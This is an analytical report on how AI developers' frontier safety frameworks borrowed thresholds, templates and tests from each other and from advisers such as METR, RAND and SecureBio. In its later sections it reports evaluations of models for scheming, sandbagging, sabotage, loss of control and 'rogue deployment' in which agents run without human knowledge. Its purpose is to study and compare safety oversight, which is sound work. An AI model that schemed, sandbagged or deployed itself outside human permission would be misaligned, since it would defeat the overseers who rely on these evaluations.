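| High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training can create a threat | Meaningful uplift for an expert with a novel threat, or for a medium-skilled person with a known one |
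| Critical | An expert can develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", anyone can create a known threat, or the model can do the whole job without human help | Meaningful uplift for an expert with a "highly dangerous novel threat", or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |

The four words alone would prove little, because security teams commonly rate software flaws from low to critical. But the companies also combined the distinctions between expert and novice and between known and novel in nearly the same order, and in places they used the same adjectives. OpenAI's and Microsoft's critical levels for cyberattacks both involve novel strategies against "hardened targets". OpenAI's covers a model that can "devise and execute" such strategies, while Microsoft's covers one that enables a skilled and well-resourced attacker to "develop and execute" them.

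Microsoft's drafters very probably consulted OpenAI's text. It was public, so they would not have needed an intermediary. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, so staff at the two companies had many other reasons to talk. The similarities between the texts would look much the same whether they came from imitation, the business partnership or a shared adviser.

In April 2025, two months after Microsoft published its scale, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels from its own. A company can thus keep part of a framework it borrowed after the source has dropped it, so anyone who compared only the latest versions would underestimate how similar the two had been.

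### Help for novices with biological weapons

Anthropic's first policy defined its ASL-3 threshold by whether a model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, not by what an attacker already knew. OpenAI specified a level of education three months later, and most developers have since described the person a dangerous model would help. The later wordings in this table come from METR and Anthropic.

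| Date | Developer | Person the model would help |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Anyone with "basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | "A non-expert" |
| July 2024 | Magic | "A non-expert malicious actor" |
| February 2025 | Meta | "Low and moderate skill actors" |
| February 2025 | G42 | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" |
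| February 2025 | Microsoft | A "medium-skilled actor", for example with a STEM education |
| February 2025 | Amazon | "A non-subject matter expert" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate STEM degrees |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "Novice" actors with "a basic relevant technical background" |

These descriptions set different bars. The less an attacker knows, the more the model has to supply before it crosses the line. A model might guide a science graduate through the work and still leave someone with one biology course stuck at the bench. It would then cross Anthropic's threshold and arguably not OpenAI's original one. (Even that is uncertain, since a physics graduate may know less biology than someone fresh from the course.)

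G42's wording is close to OpenAI's 2023 wording, and OpenAI's 2025 wording is closer to Anthropic's than to its own earlier version. Anthropic had introduced a threshold for these weapons the previous October, which gave OpenAI's staff half a year to read an earlier version of it. The similarity therefore need not mean the companies were in contact before publication, even though the last two entries are only two weeks apart, very little time to read a rival's policy, rewrite a threshold and get it approved.

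Several developers separate the risk of novices making known weapons from the risk of experts making new ones, which may be a better sign that their frameworks share an origin. OpenAI made this distinction in 2023, and Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Meta did so later. Anthropic divided the risk differently, setting its upper threshold at substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme.

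But biology could also explain the division, because most people lack the knowledge to make known agents, whereas designing a new one is hard even for a specialist. In 2023, METR was already citing biologists who argued that language models might remove some of the barriers that earlier weapons programmes had faced. Several safety teams could have read those biologists, or hired them as consultants, and arrived at the same two cases without seeing each other's drafts.

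### How much duty travelled with the wording

METR's table records whether a framework contains an element, so a vague sentence and a detailed obligation count equally. To measure this difference, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider".

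The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

These scores show that an element METR counts as present in a framework can require little of the developer. METR finds security for model weights in eleven frameworks, including those of Amazon and xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for its security measures, which fill nearly three pages and name specific encryption standards. They gave xAI 0%, because the company stated only that it had "appropriate information security standards". All twelve frameworks have safeguards on deployment, but none scored above 40% for them.

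The results are weaker still for the most demanding duty, halting development when safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had the highest score for this commitment, 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. xAI earned its score by writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, which hardly commits it to doing so, and METR does not credit it with a condition for halting development.

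The 54% ceiling is probably the most useful figure for the question of borrowing. All of those stronger provisions were public, and competitors could have copied them for free, but most did not. Some of the best provisions came from companies with less advanced models. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five, which the researchers took to be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For example, G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance and scored 90% for external review, while Google DeepMind scored 10%.

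The researchers acknowledge most of the scores' limits. They chose an aspirational standard, which made low marks likely. They judged only published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised. They assessed whether a process existed on paper but could not tell whether it was any good. Four people scored or reviewed the frameworks, and others might draw the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed differently.

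SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had contributed to G42's framework, which came third. An organisation that grades a document it helped to write will tend to find its own ideas there. The score may still be right, but G42's high position is weaker evidence of independent good practice because of this overlap, and fairly good evidence that outside help can change a text.

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework at one point in time, whereas Zhu followed commitments from one version to the next. The corpus, published in September 2026, has 43 framework versions from the twelve developers, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Zhu traced twelve revisions from the seven developers with at least two labelled versions. Zhu defined a commitment as any statement binding the company to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may", and counted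 a change as material if it altered, for instance, the commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible or what would follow from a result.

Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments were losses of some kind, and some involved only small changes in wording. Google DeepMind's threshold for research automation originally referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The later version compares it with "historical rates" and gives no figure. OpenAI's first framework promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. The second keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.

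The most important example is from October 2024, when, according to Zhu, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", though a narrower rule on pausing training remained until version 3.0. Seven companies published their first frameworks four months after the October change. If their drafters worked from Anthropic's then-current text, they started from a weaker commitment than the one that had made the policy famous. Meta, one of the seven, still promised to stop developing any model whose critical risks it could not mitigate.

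Zhu's figure counts a commitment as weakened if a change made it looser in one respect, even if it became stricter in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls to 70%. The figure also excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 revision. No other person checked the coding independently. A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass through 710 commitments, Zhu reviewed about a third of them individually, and further runs of Claude models served as the reliability checks. Anthropic's own policies account for two of the twelve revisions. Agreement in the reliability checks was good on whether commitments had weakened but lower on whether the company had announced it. Having a second person code the commitments would be a clear improvement, but the share would have to be very wrong for the overall direction to reverse.

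Stelling and colleagues had reported similar changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, such as xAI's change from "would" to "may". Zhu used some of those cases to calibrate the coding, so the two studies are not fully independent. Both studies track changes within companies, so they show that duties were weak or weakening while the vocabulary spread, but not that a duty was lost as it passed from one company to another.

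Several companies' frameworks include an exception tied to what competitors do. By 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI included a similar clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 version let it weigh its risks against those of competitors, which the previous version had not. METR had suggested an exception for dangerous competitors in 2023, on condition that a company using it told its employees, its board and the state that its scaling was no longer safe. The developers could have taken the idea from METR, but companies that compete this hard have an obvious interest in such a clause, and their lawyers probably didn't need anyone to suggest it.

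## Advisers who help companies draft frameworks

METR was promoting the idea of a responsible scaling policy before any company had adopted one. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), its policy director, Chris Painter, traces the idea to early 2023, when METR worked out what to ask of AI companies with help from Paul Christiano and other advisers. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded. On 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic published its policy, ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC. It took the name METR that December.

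A week after Anthropic's policy came out, METR published its own account of what such a policy should contain. It credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanked Painter and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, for help with framing and language. METR wrote that it had been consulting with "several parties", and a footnote to that phrase linked to Anthropic's announcement, a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary. So METR seems to have been discussing the idea with a company and with politicians in two countries at about the same time.

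METR expected the idea to spread because people who disagreed about AI could all accept it. Someone who wanted a moratorium would get a promise to stop if tests found danger, and someone who thought the worry premature would give up nothing unless that happened. METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It also expected the people who had put the early policies into practice to become valuable to regulators, who would have "people to hire". DiMaggio and Powell would have predicted something similar, but METR was recommending it.

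### Five components and the first policy

METR outlined five components and offered sample language for each, so a developer could copy the wording as well as the headings. The table lists METR's questions, paraphrased, beside what Anthropic had published the week before.

| Component | METR's question | Anthropic's policy of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which signs of dangerous capability would make further scaling unsafe? | A definition of ASL-3 models: much higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomous replication |
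| Protections | Which safeguards are necessary to contain the risk? | Separate measures for storing a model's weights and for letting anyone use it |
| Evaluation | How will the developer catch early warning signs promptly? | Tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months |
| Response | Will the developer pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly? | A pause in training, and an immediate lockdown of the weights if a model has already passed the next level |
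| Accountability | How can others check that the developer keeps its word and does not rush changes? | Board approval for changes, quarterly reports to the board by a named officer, and published test results where possible |

Anthropic's policy closely matches METR's first four components but is a weaker match on accountability. METR wanted outsiders to be able to verify and criticise what a developer did, while Anthropic relied mostly on its own board and staff to check that it followed the policy, though it called for outside reviews of its security. Anthropic also included a ladder of safety levels, which is not among METR's five components. It modelled the ladder loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms.

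Anthropic published first, so it can't have copied METR's page. But by Anthropic's own account, METR did not simply write down what Anthropic had done. Anthropic described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals", and in its announcement it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework. These statements are better evidence of contact than any resemblance between the texts.

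The order of publication does not show who thought of each component. METR had advised Anthropic on its commitments, so it had probably seen a complete policy being drafted before it published its list of the components a policy needs. Some items on the list could have come from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also named government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US as influences.

The testing schedule shows how hard it is to trace where a clause came from. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods) and every three months, with a safety buffer in case a model improved faster than expected. Eight months later, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training after the main run), also with a "safety buffer".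 Google DeepMind thanked METR for "contributing their expertise", so METR could have passed on the rule. But Google DeepMind also cited Anthropic's policy in a footnote and could have taken the rule from there. METR later used the same kind of schedule in its own sample texts, with different numbers. The form of the rule has stayed the same while the numbers have changed, probably because nobody has a strong reason to prefer four to six.

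### What companies ask an adviser

Painter gave his talk in early 2025, while companies were still publishing that February's wave of frameworks. He said METR "directly advises and helps many companies" with these policies, and described the work as deriving each threshold again from first principles with whoever is in the room.

Companies often ask METR whether a test measures added risk or only shows that a model can repeat what a Google search would find. They also ask which benchmarks can stand in for each threshold and which outside organisations could run the tests. Start-ups also ask whether they can afford the security. One person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean stopping a 30-person team's research and having everyone work on security.

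Companies seldom ask why they should adopt particular security measures. Painter attributes this to the many people large companies already employ to protect email and other services from foreign states. He says these companies "sort of just need to know what is common" in other companies' commitments.

METR helps companies imitate each other and also influences them through its professional advice. When a company asks what its rivals have promised, METR only saves it the time of reading their frameworks, but when it asks which test would reveal a dangerous capability, it wants METR's own judgement. A company that has never spoken to METR can also use its public collection of excerpts to compare frameworks and learn what is normal.

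Painter also said he had become less concerned about models that copy themselves across the internet and more concerned about models that automate AI research. Frameworks shifted the same way between 2023 and 2025. METR's advice may not have caused this shift, because the companies had been thinking about research automation for some time. Anthropic had listed autonomous AI research among its guesses for ASL-4 in 2023, and Google DeepMind set two levels for it in May 2024. METR had also mentioned the danger in 2023. Painter said that companies rarely questioned this threshold because they found it intuitive that if a model can improve itself, it's very hard to rule out any other danger.

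### G42 and its two advisers

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is the best-documented client among the later developers. When it published its framework in February 2025, G42 (2025) announced that METR and SaferAI had "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies" in it. On its website, G42 describes the framework as a collaboration with both organisations. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later scored all twelve frameworks.

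Outsiders may well have influenced G42's capability thresholds too, although governance and mitigation do not obviously include them. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reports that G42's risk analysis draws on outside AI safety experts in areas including biological risks and cybersecurity.

G42's biological threshold, as quoted in METR's collection, covers models that could enable someone with "only introductory biology experience" to develop a weapon, and models that could help design new weapons that do far more damage. The first case is worded much like OpenAI's 2023 text, and Google DeepMind uses a similar pair of cases.

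The layout of G42's framework also resembles Google DeepMind's. Each of Anthropic's safety levels covers both security for the weights and controls on use, whereas Google DeepMind has separate sets of levels for "security mitigations" and "deployment mitigations". G42 likewise has four Security Mitigation Levels and four Deployment Mitigation Levels. METR had helped both companies and could have suggested the design to G42. Google DeepMind's framework had also been online for nearly nine months, and a competent drafter at G42 would surely have read it.

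G42 publicly credited METR as an adviser, but its framework set no threshold for automated AI research, which METR's policy director, Painter, regarded as a central reason for strict security. G42 set thresholds only for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and listed autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. Leaving out automated AI research may have been sensible for a company some way behind the frontier, and METR may have agreed.

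### Which developers credit outsiders

At least six of the twelve developers have described some outside help, either in a framework or when announcing one.

| Developer | Outsiders | What they helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Christiano and ARC Evals; the team behind a RAND report | The general approach and the replication tests; security measures |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | METR | "Responsible Capability Scaling" |
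| Magic, 2024 | "Relevant experts" | Detailed tests, which Magic had still to develop |
| Meta, 2025 | Specialists at workshops | Identifying catastrophic outcomes |
| G42, 2025 | METR and SaferAI | Governance and risk mitigation |
| xAI, 2025 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A benchmark of biology and chemistry questions |

The credited advisers gave very different amounts of help. METR helped with the basic design of Anthropic's policy. SecureBio's contribution was narrower, but it directly affects xAI's release decisions, because xAI requires a model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the benchmark's restricted questions before release.

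METR or its predecessor appears in three rows. Painter's "many companies" presumably means more than three, so a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that a company worked alone. Companies may leave advice unmentioned because it is confidential or because they want to present the policy as their own. They may also advertise it because a respected adviser's name makes a framework look more serious, so a short acknowledgement could reflect anything from one meeting to months of drafting.

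### METR's example frameworks

A company can also use METR's wording without hiring or even contacting METR. METR has written two example frameworks, both close to templates in the ordinary sense.

The simpler one, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, is for developers whose models lag behind the leading ones. The template cites an essay from December 2024, and a copy existed by April 2025, so it probably dates from that winter. The developer fills in blanks, such as a maximum score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the template lists the scores of well-known models for reference. The developer only has to run cheap tests as long as its models stay below every maximum and have no special training on chemical or biological data. Once a model fails any of these conditions, the developer must follow stricter measures, with dangerous-capability tests, outside review and a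 duty to halt.

A small company can use the template to adopt a halting rule years before it expects to need one. The rule requires very little of the company at first, so the template is easy to accept, but adopting it is also weak evidence of what the company would do when the stricter measures applied.

Some details in this template also appear in G42's framework. The template provides for an outside organisation to audit compliance every year, which G42 also promised to arrange. Both texts mention that biological design tools (specialised models for work such as designing proteins) may need their own measures. This point is unusual enough to suggest a common source. But G42 published its framework in February 2025, and METR may have finished the template before or after that, so the ideas could have passed from METR to G42, its client, or from G42 to METR. G42 also works in molecular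 biology and had its own reasons to think about design tools.

The longer text, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), is written in the voice of an imaginary frontier developer. METR supplied the August 2025 version as an editable Word file and released it into the public domain, so anyone may copy it without permission or credit. This version draws mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and then on METR's own collection of framework excerpts. The April 2025 version followed a draft of the code, and METR offered it in English, French and Chinese.

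Square brackets mark where a developer must supply its own content. In the April version, METR told developers to describe their planned safeguards "to whatever level of detail is available". In August it left the threshold for harmful manipulation blank and noted that the developer should define one it could measure.

Where METR did supply wording, much of it came from companies. Its April threshold for automated research was in effect assembled from three developers' texts. The threshold describes a model that can substantially automate "the AI R&D pipeline" and gives two alternative signs of this. One is a "dramatic acceleration" in "the rate of effective compute scaling", which is Magic's phrase from July 2024. The other is replacing "entry-level" researchers, as in Anthropic's policy, "at a fraction of human labor costs", as in Google DeepMind's first framework.

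Microsoft had already borrowed from Google DeepMind, apparently without using METR's template. Its highest autonomy level, published in February 2025, describes a model that could take over all of AI research "at a fraction of human labor costs". The full definition shares thirteen consecutive words with one that Google DeepMind had published nine months earlier, so Microsoft's drafters, or someone helping them, very likely worked from Google DeepMind's text.

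A clause can therefore pass from one developer into METR's collection, then into METR's template, and then to another developer. If a future framework resembles the template, this will show that METR's wording spread, but the idea may have started elsewhere.

### A biological threshold based on three companies' decisions

The April version set the biological threshold at "expert-level, interactive guidance" that makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. Amazon had used the phrase "expert-level, interactive instruction" in February. The definition is clear enough in principle but hard to apply, because no one can test it by carrying out a real attack.

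In August METR added a practical test. It proposed presuming that a model had reached the threshold if its scores on biology benchmarks were similar to those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants, indicated otherwise. METR noted that the developers of those three models had treated them as possibly having reached the companies' own versions of the threshold.

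METR's test has advantages for a company without a biosecurity team. The company can compare benchmark scores instead of settling a question that specialists dispute, and it can't easily persuade itself that its own model is an exception. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had acted as a precaution, without establishing that their models gave dangerous help. A developer that adopted the test would base its own threshold on decisions they made under uncertainty. If the three had been too cautious, or if their benchmarks measured the wrong thing, the developer would repeat the mistake, and its agreement with them would look like independent confirmation.

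The test also ties the threshold to the models of mid-2025, much as OpenAI ties its baseline to the tools of 2021.

All twelve developers had published a first framework by February 2025, so none of them can have based it on the August text. They could have used the text in revisions, and other companies could have started from it. Copying would be hard to prove because the licence requires no credit, but the figure of 100 deaths and the list of three named models in METR's biological threshold would reveal it. Neither appears in any of the nine biological thresholds that METR quoted from developers in December 2025, so the clause had not reached those frameworks by then.

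### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, provided a template for one chapter of the frameworks. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks levels of protection by the attackers each should defeat. Painter called the report "very influential on a lot of the company's policies" and described the lower levels as roughly ordinary commercial practice. The table covers the three upper levels and uses METR's summaries of the attackers.

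| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Google DeepMind's equivalent, May 2024 | Use in METR's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Most malicious actors, and insiders | Levels 1 and 2 | Biological and cyber thresholds |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber organisations | Levels 2 and 3 | Automated AI research, April 2025 (level 4 or higher) |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by leading cyber organisations | Level 4 | Suggested for consideration in the pre-frontier template |

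In September 2023, Anthropic based its summary of security measures on a "forthcoming" report by Sella Nevo of RAND, Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs and others, and consulted the team while writing its commitments. Under ASL-3, criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the model weights, and states should be able to do so only at significant expense. Anthropic's use of the report is one of the few cases in which the documents prove that material reached a framework through contact rather than publication.

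By May 2024, Google DeepMind had cited a public RAND working paper in a footnote and given the approximate RAND equivalent for each of its own security levels above the ordinary industry standard. The citation is enough to explain how RAND's levels reached the company, without assuming that an adviser passed them on.

RAND's scale leaves the most important choice to the developer, which must still decide how dangerous a model has to be before it needs a given level. Two companies can therefore apply level 3 to quite different models. METR's own example required level 4 or higher for automated AI research in April 2025, but only level 3 or higher in August. The change did not necessarily weaken the requirement, because METR had also redefined the threshold. In the August version, a model could cross it by completing, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight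 hours. That is probably easier than replacing entry-level researchers, which was the April threshold.

Companies with extensive security expertise of their own still adopted RAND's scale. Each company's experts know how to protect its own systems, but its internal standards would mean little to anyone else, while a regulator or a competitor could recognise RAND's levels. This fits Painter's remark that companies mainly want to know what others have promised.

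### Disclaimers and criticism

METR does not claim to set a standard. It says in its index of company policies that listing a document is not an endorsement, and it calls its example frameworks "illustrative only". In the August 2025 text, it warned that the listed safeguards might be insufficient and invited developers to adopt other commitments.

The November 2025 revision added a key showing which passages derive from the EU's code, which from California's law and which from neither. METR wrote that it did not believe the text was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend the text "absent regulatory requirements". It was therefore circulating the sample clauses largely because developers now had legal duties to meet. As with the personnel managers whom Dobbin studied, professionals supplied much of the wording that companies needed because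 of the law.

METR is probably sincere in its disclaimers, but they protect its reputation more than they limit its influence, because a drafter with a deadline can copy the clauses and delete the disclaimers.

There is a good case for having one adviser work with many companies. Painter described the frameworks as a "pseudo-standard" that lets outsiders compare the safety plans of very different developers. Comparison would be much harder if each company had invented its own structure. A small company also gets help that it could not easily find elsewhere. But an adviser's mistakes can spread as easily as its good ideas. If METR chose a poor test for a dangerous capability, several companies could adopt it, and each might be reassured that the others had done the same.

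In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue from late 2023, one participant complained that people were confusing Anthropic's policy with the much better, ideal one that people at ARC Evals (later renamed METR) had in mind. Anthropic's was the only actual policy at the time, and the participant thought it had no teeth. Approval of the ideal could then make Anthropic's policy look stronger than it was. This confusion could easily arise around METR because it had advised Anthropic and was also promoting the general idea.

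The same critic feared that AI companies were capturing the safety field. The critic argued that most people working on AI safety already had jobs at those companies and would soon be unable to withdraw their support without damaging their careers. On this view, the influence runs from the companies to their advisers. METR's dealings with G42 and Anthropic are compatible with some of this worry but don't settle the matter. Anthropic adopted METR's outline but kept control of most of the checks, and an adviser that companies can ignore has limited power to insist on more.

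The other participant agreed that the name was poor but defended the policies, arguing that a written commitment gives critics something definite to attack and employees something to cite if their company breaks it. This participant thought even a bad policy from another company would be progress, because people could then argue about its contents.

Both disliked "responsible scaling" because it implied that a company could keep scaling responsibly, and they preferred "Conditional Pause Commitments". Their term did not catch on, but METR's own term has not spread very far either. By 2025 Painter was using "frontier safety policy" as a neutral name. Google DeepMind described its first framework as part of a conversation about "Responsible Capability Scaling". By April 2026 it had changed this to "Frontier AI Safety and Security Frameworks", which is close to the EU code's name for the document.

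## Third-party evaluators and the tests they share

A company that rejects METR's sample clauses may still need outsiders to help it decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most thresholds are phrases, such as "significantly help" or "meaningful uplift", so someone has to choose a task that stands in for the danger, run the model on it and decide which score is worrying. In practice, the threshold then means roughly what the test measures. Two companies that use the same test therefore share part of a threshold, even if their drafters have never met and their frameworks word it differently.

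SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that xAI credited, makes the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard covering nine companies, reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all ran this test on recent models, and that OpenAI used 350 unpublished SecureBio troubleshooting questions. All four companies therefore treat skill at rescuing failed experiments as a warning sign. The judgement that this is the hard part of making a weapon came at least partly from SecureBio.

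The four companies still reached different conclusions. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for biology. Anthropic could not confidently say whether Claude Opus 4.7 had reached its lower biological threshold, so it required protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the alert level that precedes its threshold, and xAI gave Grok 4.1 no risk level. These decisions are compatible because the models differ and the companies had other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts. But a shared test seems to determine which capabilities companies look for much more than the level of capability they will accept.

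### From a measure of task length to a threshold

In March 2025 METR introduced a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h, the time horizon, is the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. Length is measured in human working time, and a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR estimated that the time horizon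 of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024.

Five months later, in August, METR used the time horizon in its example framework. The framework's threshold for automated AI research is success half the time on machine-learning projects of at least eight hours. Both the success rate and the use of hours as the unit come from the time horizon. Eight hours is a sensible choice, about one working day, but the measure doesn't show that danger starts there. The trend also gives a rough date for reaching the threshold. A model with a one-hour horizon would need three doublings to reach eight hours, which would take 21 months at the old pace.

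The test then began to run out of tasks hard enough for leading models. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that leading models could already complete many of them. A developer that had copied the August clause would have needed the most precision where METR had the fewest tasks. METR started building longer tasks. When an evaluator rebuilds a test like this, it also slightly shifts the threshold at every company that relies on the test, without anyone editing a framework.

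Human working time has become a common unit outside METR. The UK AI Security Institute used it to describe how far Claude Opus 4.7 got in a simulated attack on a corporate network, and OpenAI tests its models on internal research problems that each took senior staff at least a day. This is weak evidence that they borrowed the unit from METR, because managers were already measuring work in person-hours long before anyone tested a language model.

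Google DeepMind's use of RE-Bench is much firmer evidence. RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research-engineering tasks that each take a person several hours. Google DeepMind treats it as a leading indicator for two thresholds, one for accelerating AI research and one for automating it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it left out two tasks that needed internet access, ran the other five with a nearly unchanged version of METR's agent software, and compared the scores with those of human solutions. The model's average score stayed below the alert level. Google DeepMind's framework no longer gives a figure for acceleration, so in practice these five METR tasks largely define that threshold.

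Anthropic and OpenAI do not base the decision on this test. Anthropic considered the trend in its models' general capabilities and the judgement of its responsible scaling officer, and used task-based tests as background. OpenAI relied largely on problems from its own research. The three companies' thresholds for automated research are worded similarly, but in practice they have less in common than the biological thresholds do.

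### Which evaluators tested which models

The table draws on METR's accounts of its own work and on information the Future of Life Institute gathered from system cards and a company survey. Apollo Research tests models for deception, including scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company. Its co-founder Dan Lahav helped write RAND's report on protecting model weights.

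| Evaluator | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Early access only; assessed GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5; reviewed risk reports | Assessed internal models in early 2026 | Assessed internal models in early 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sandbagging | None named | Yes, area not specified | Loss of control, awareness of being tested |
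| SecureBio | Biology | Its test only | Its test only | Biosecurity |
| Irregular | Cybersecurity | None named | None named | Cybersecurity |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity, safeguards | Cybersecurity, alignment | None named | None named |
| US CAISI | Biology, cybersecurity | None named | None named | None named |
| Others | Gray Swan, FAR.AI | None named | Dreadnode, Vaultis | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |

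Apollo worked with three of the four developers, and for at least two of them, OpenAI and Meta, it examined the same kind of risk. It tested Meta's Muse Spark for loss of control, a risk that Meta added to its framework in April 2026. Apollo may have helped persuade Meta to add it. Meta may equally have added it because several rivals already tracked it, and then looked for an evaluator to test for it.

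xAI named no outside evaluator for Grok 4.1, but it used SecureBio's virology questions and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that Anthropic and Meta also use. A developer can therefore share tests with its rivals without dealing with any of their evaluators. An evaluator can also work without the developer. METR tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can pass on. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This should keep one company's test scores from reaching another, but a researcher can still remember which question was revealing and may well ask it again at the next company.

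### METR's assessments for OpenAI and Anthropic

Before GPT-5's release in 2025, METR assessed the model's abilities and whether it, or models likely to follow soon, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR did similar work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that autumn. It also advised OpenAI on the risk assessment for gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, and published a summary of that advice. METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of capacity and had begun a longer pilot with OpenAI to examine AI research and loss of control at regular intervals.

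At Anthropic, METR mostly reviewed the company's arguments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed the report's claim that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could check the material withheld from the public. It still had to accept many of Anthropic's statements on good faith, and its reviewers did not think the process would work if a developer tried to manipulate it.

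Anthropic described the pilot as "practice for potential future Responsible Scaling Policy obligations" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Four months later, version 3.0 of the policy committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, separately from model releases. METR had said in its autumn progress report that it wanted to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. The two plans are similar, and the organisations were working together at the time. But someone inside Anthropic had been pressing for the new version since February 2025, so either organisation could have got the idea from the other.

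METR's next reviews led to changes in the reports. METR reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in places. When METR (2026) released both reviews, it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version.

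METR was more critical in May, when it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about the risks from automated research (METR 2026). Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A threshold based on replacing researchers could therefore leave a company unprepared for models that doubled the pace of its research without replacing anyone.

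For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also asked four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the same questions about how they used and monitored AI agents. The companies answered and gave METR access to internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission.

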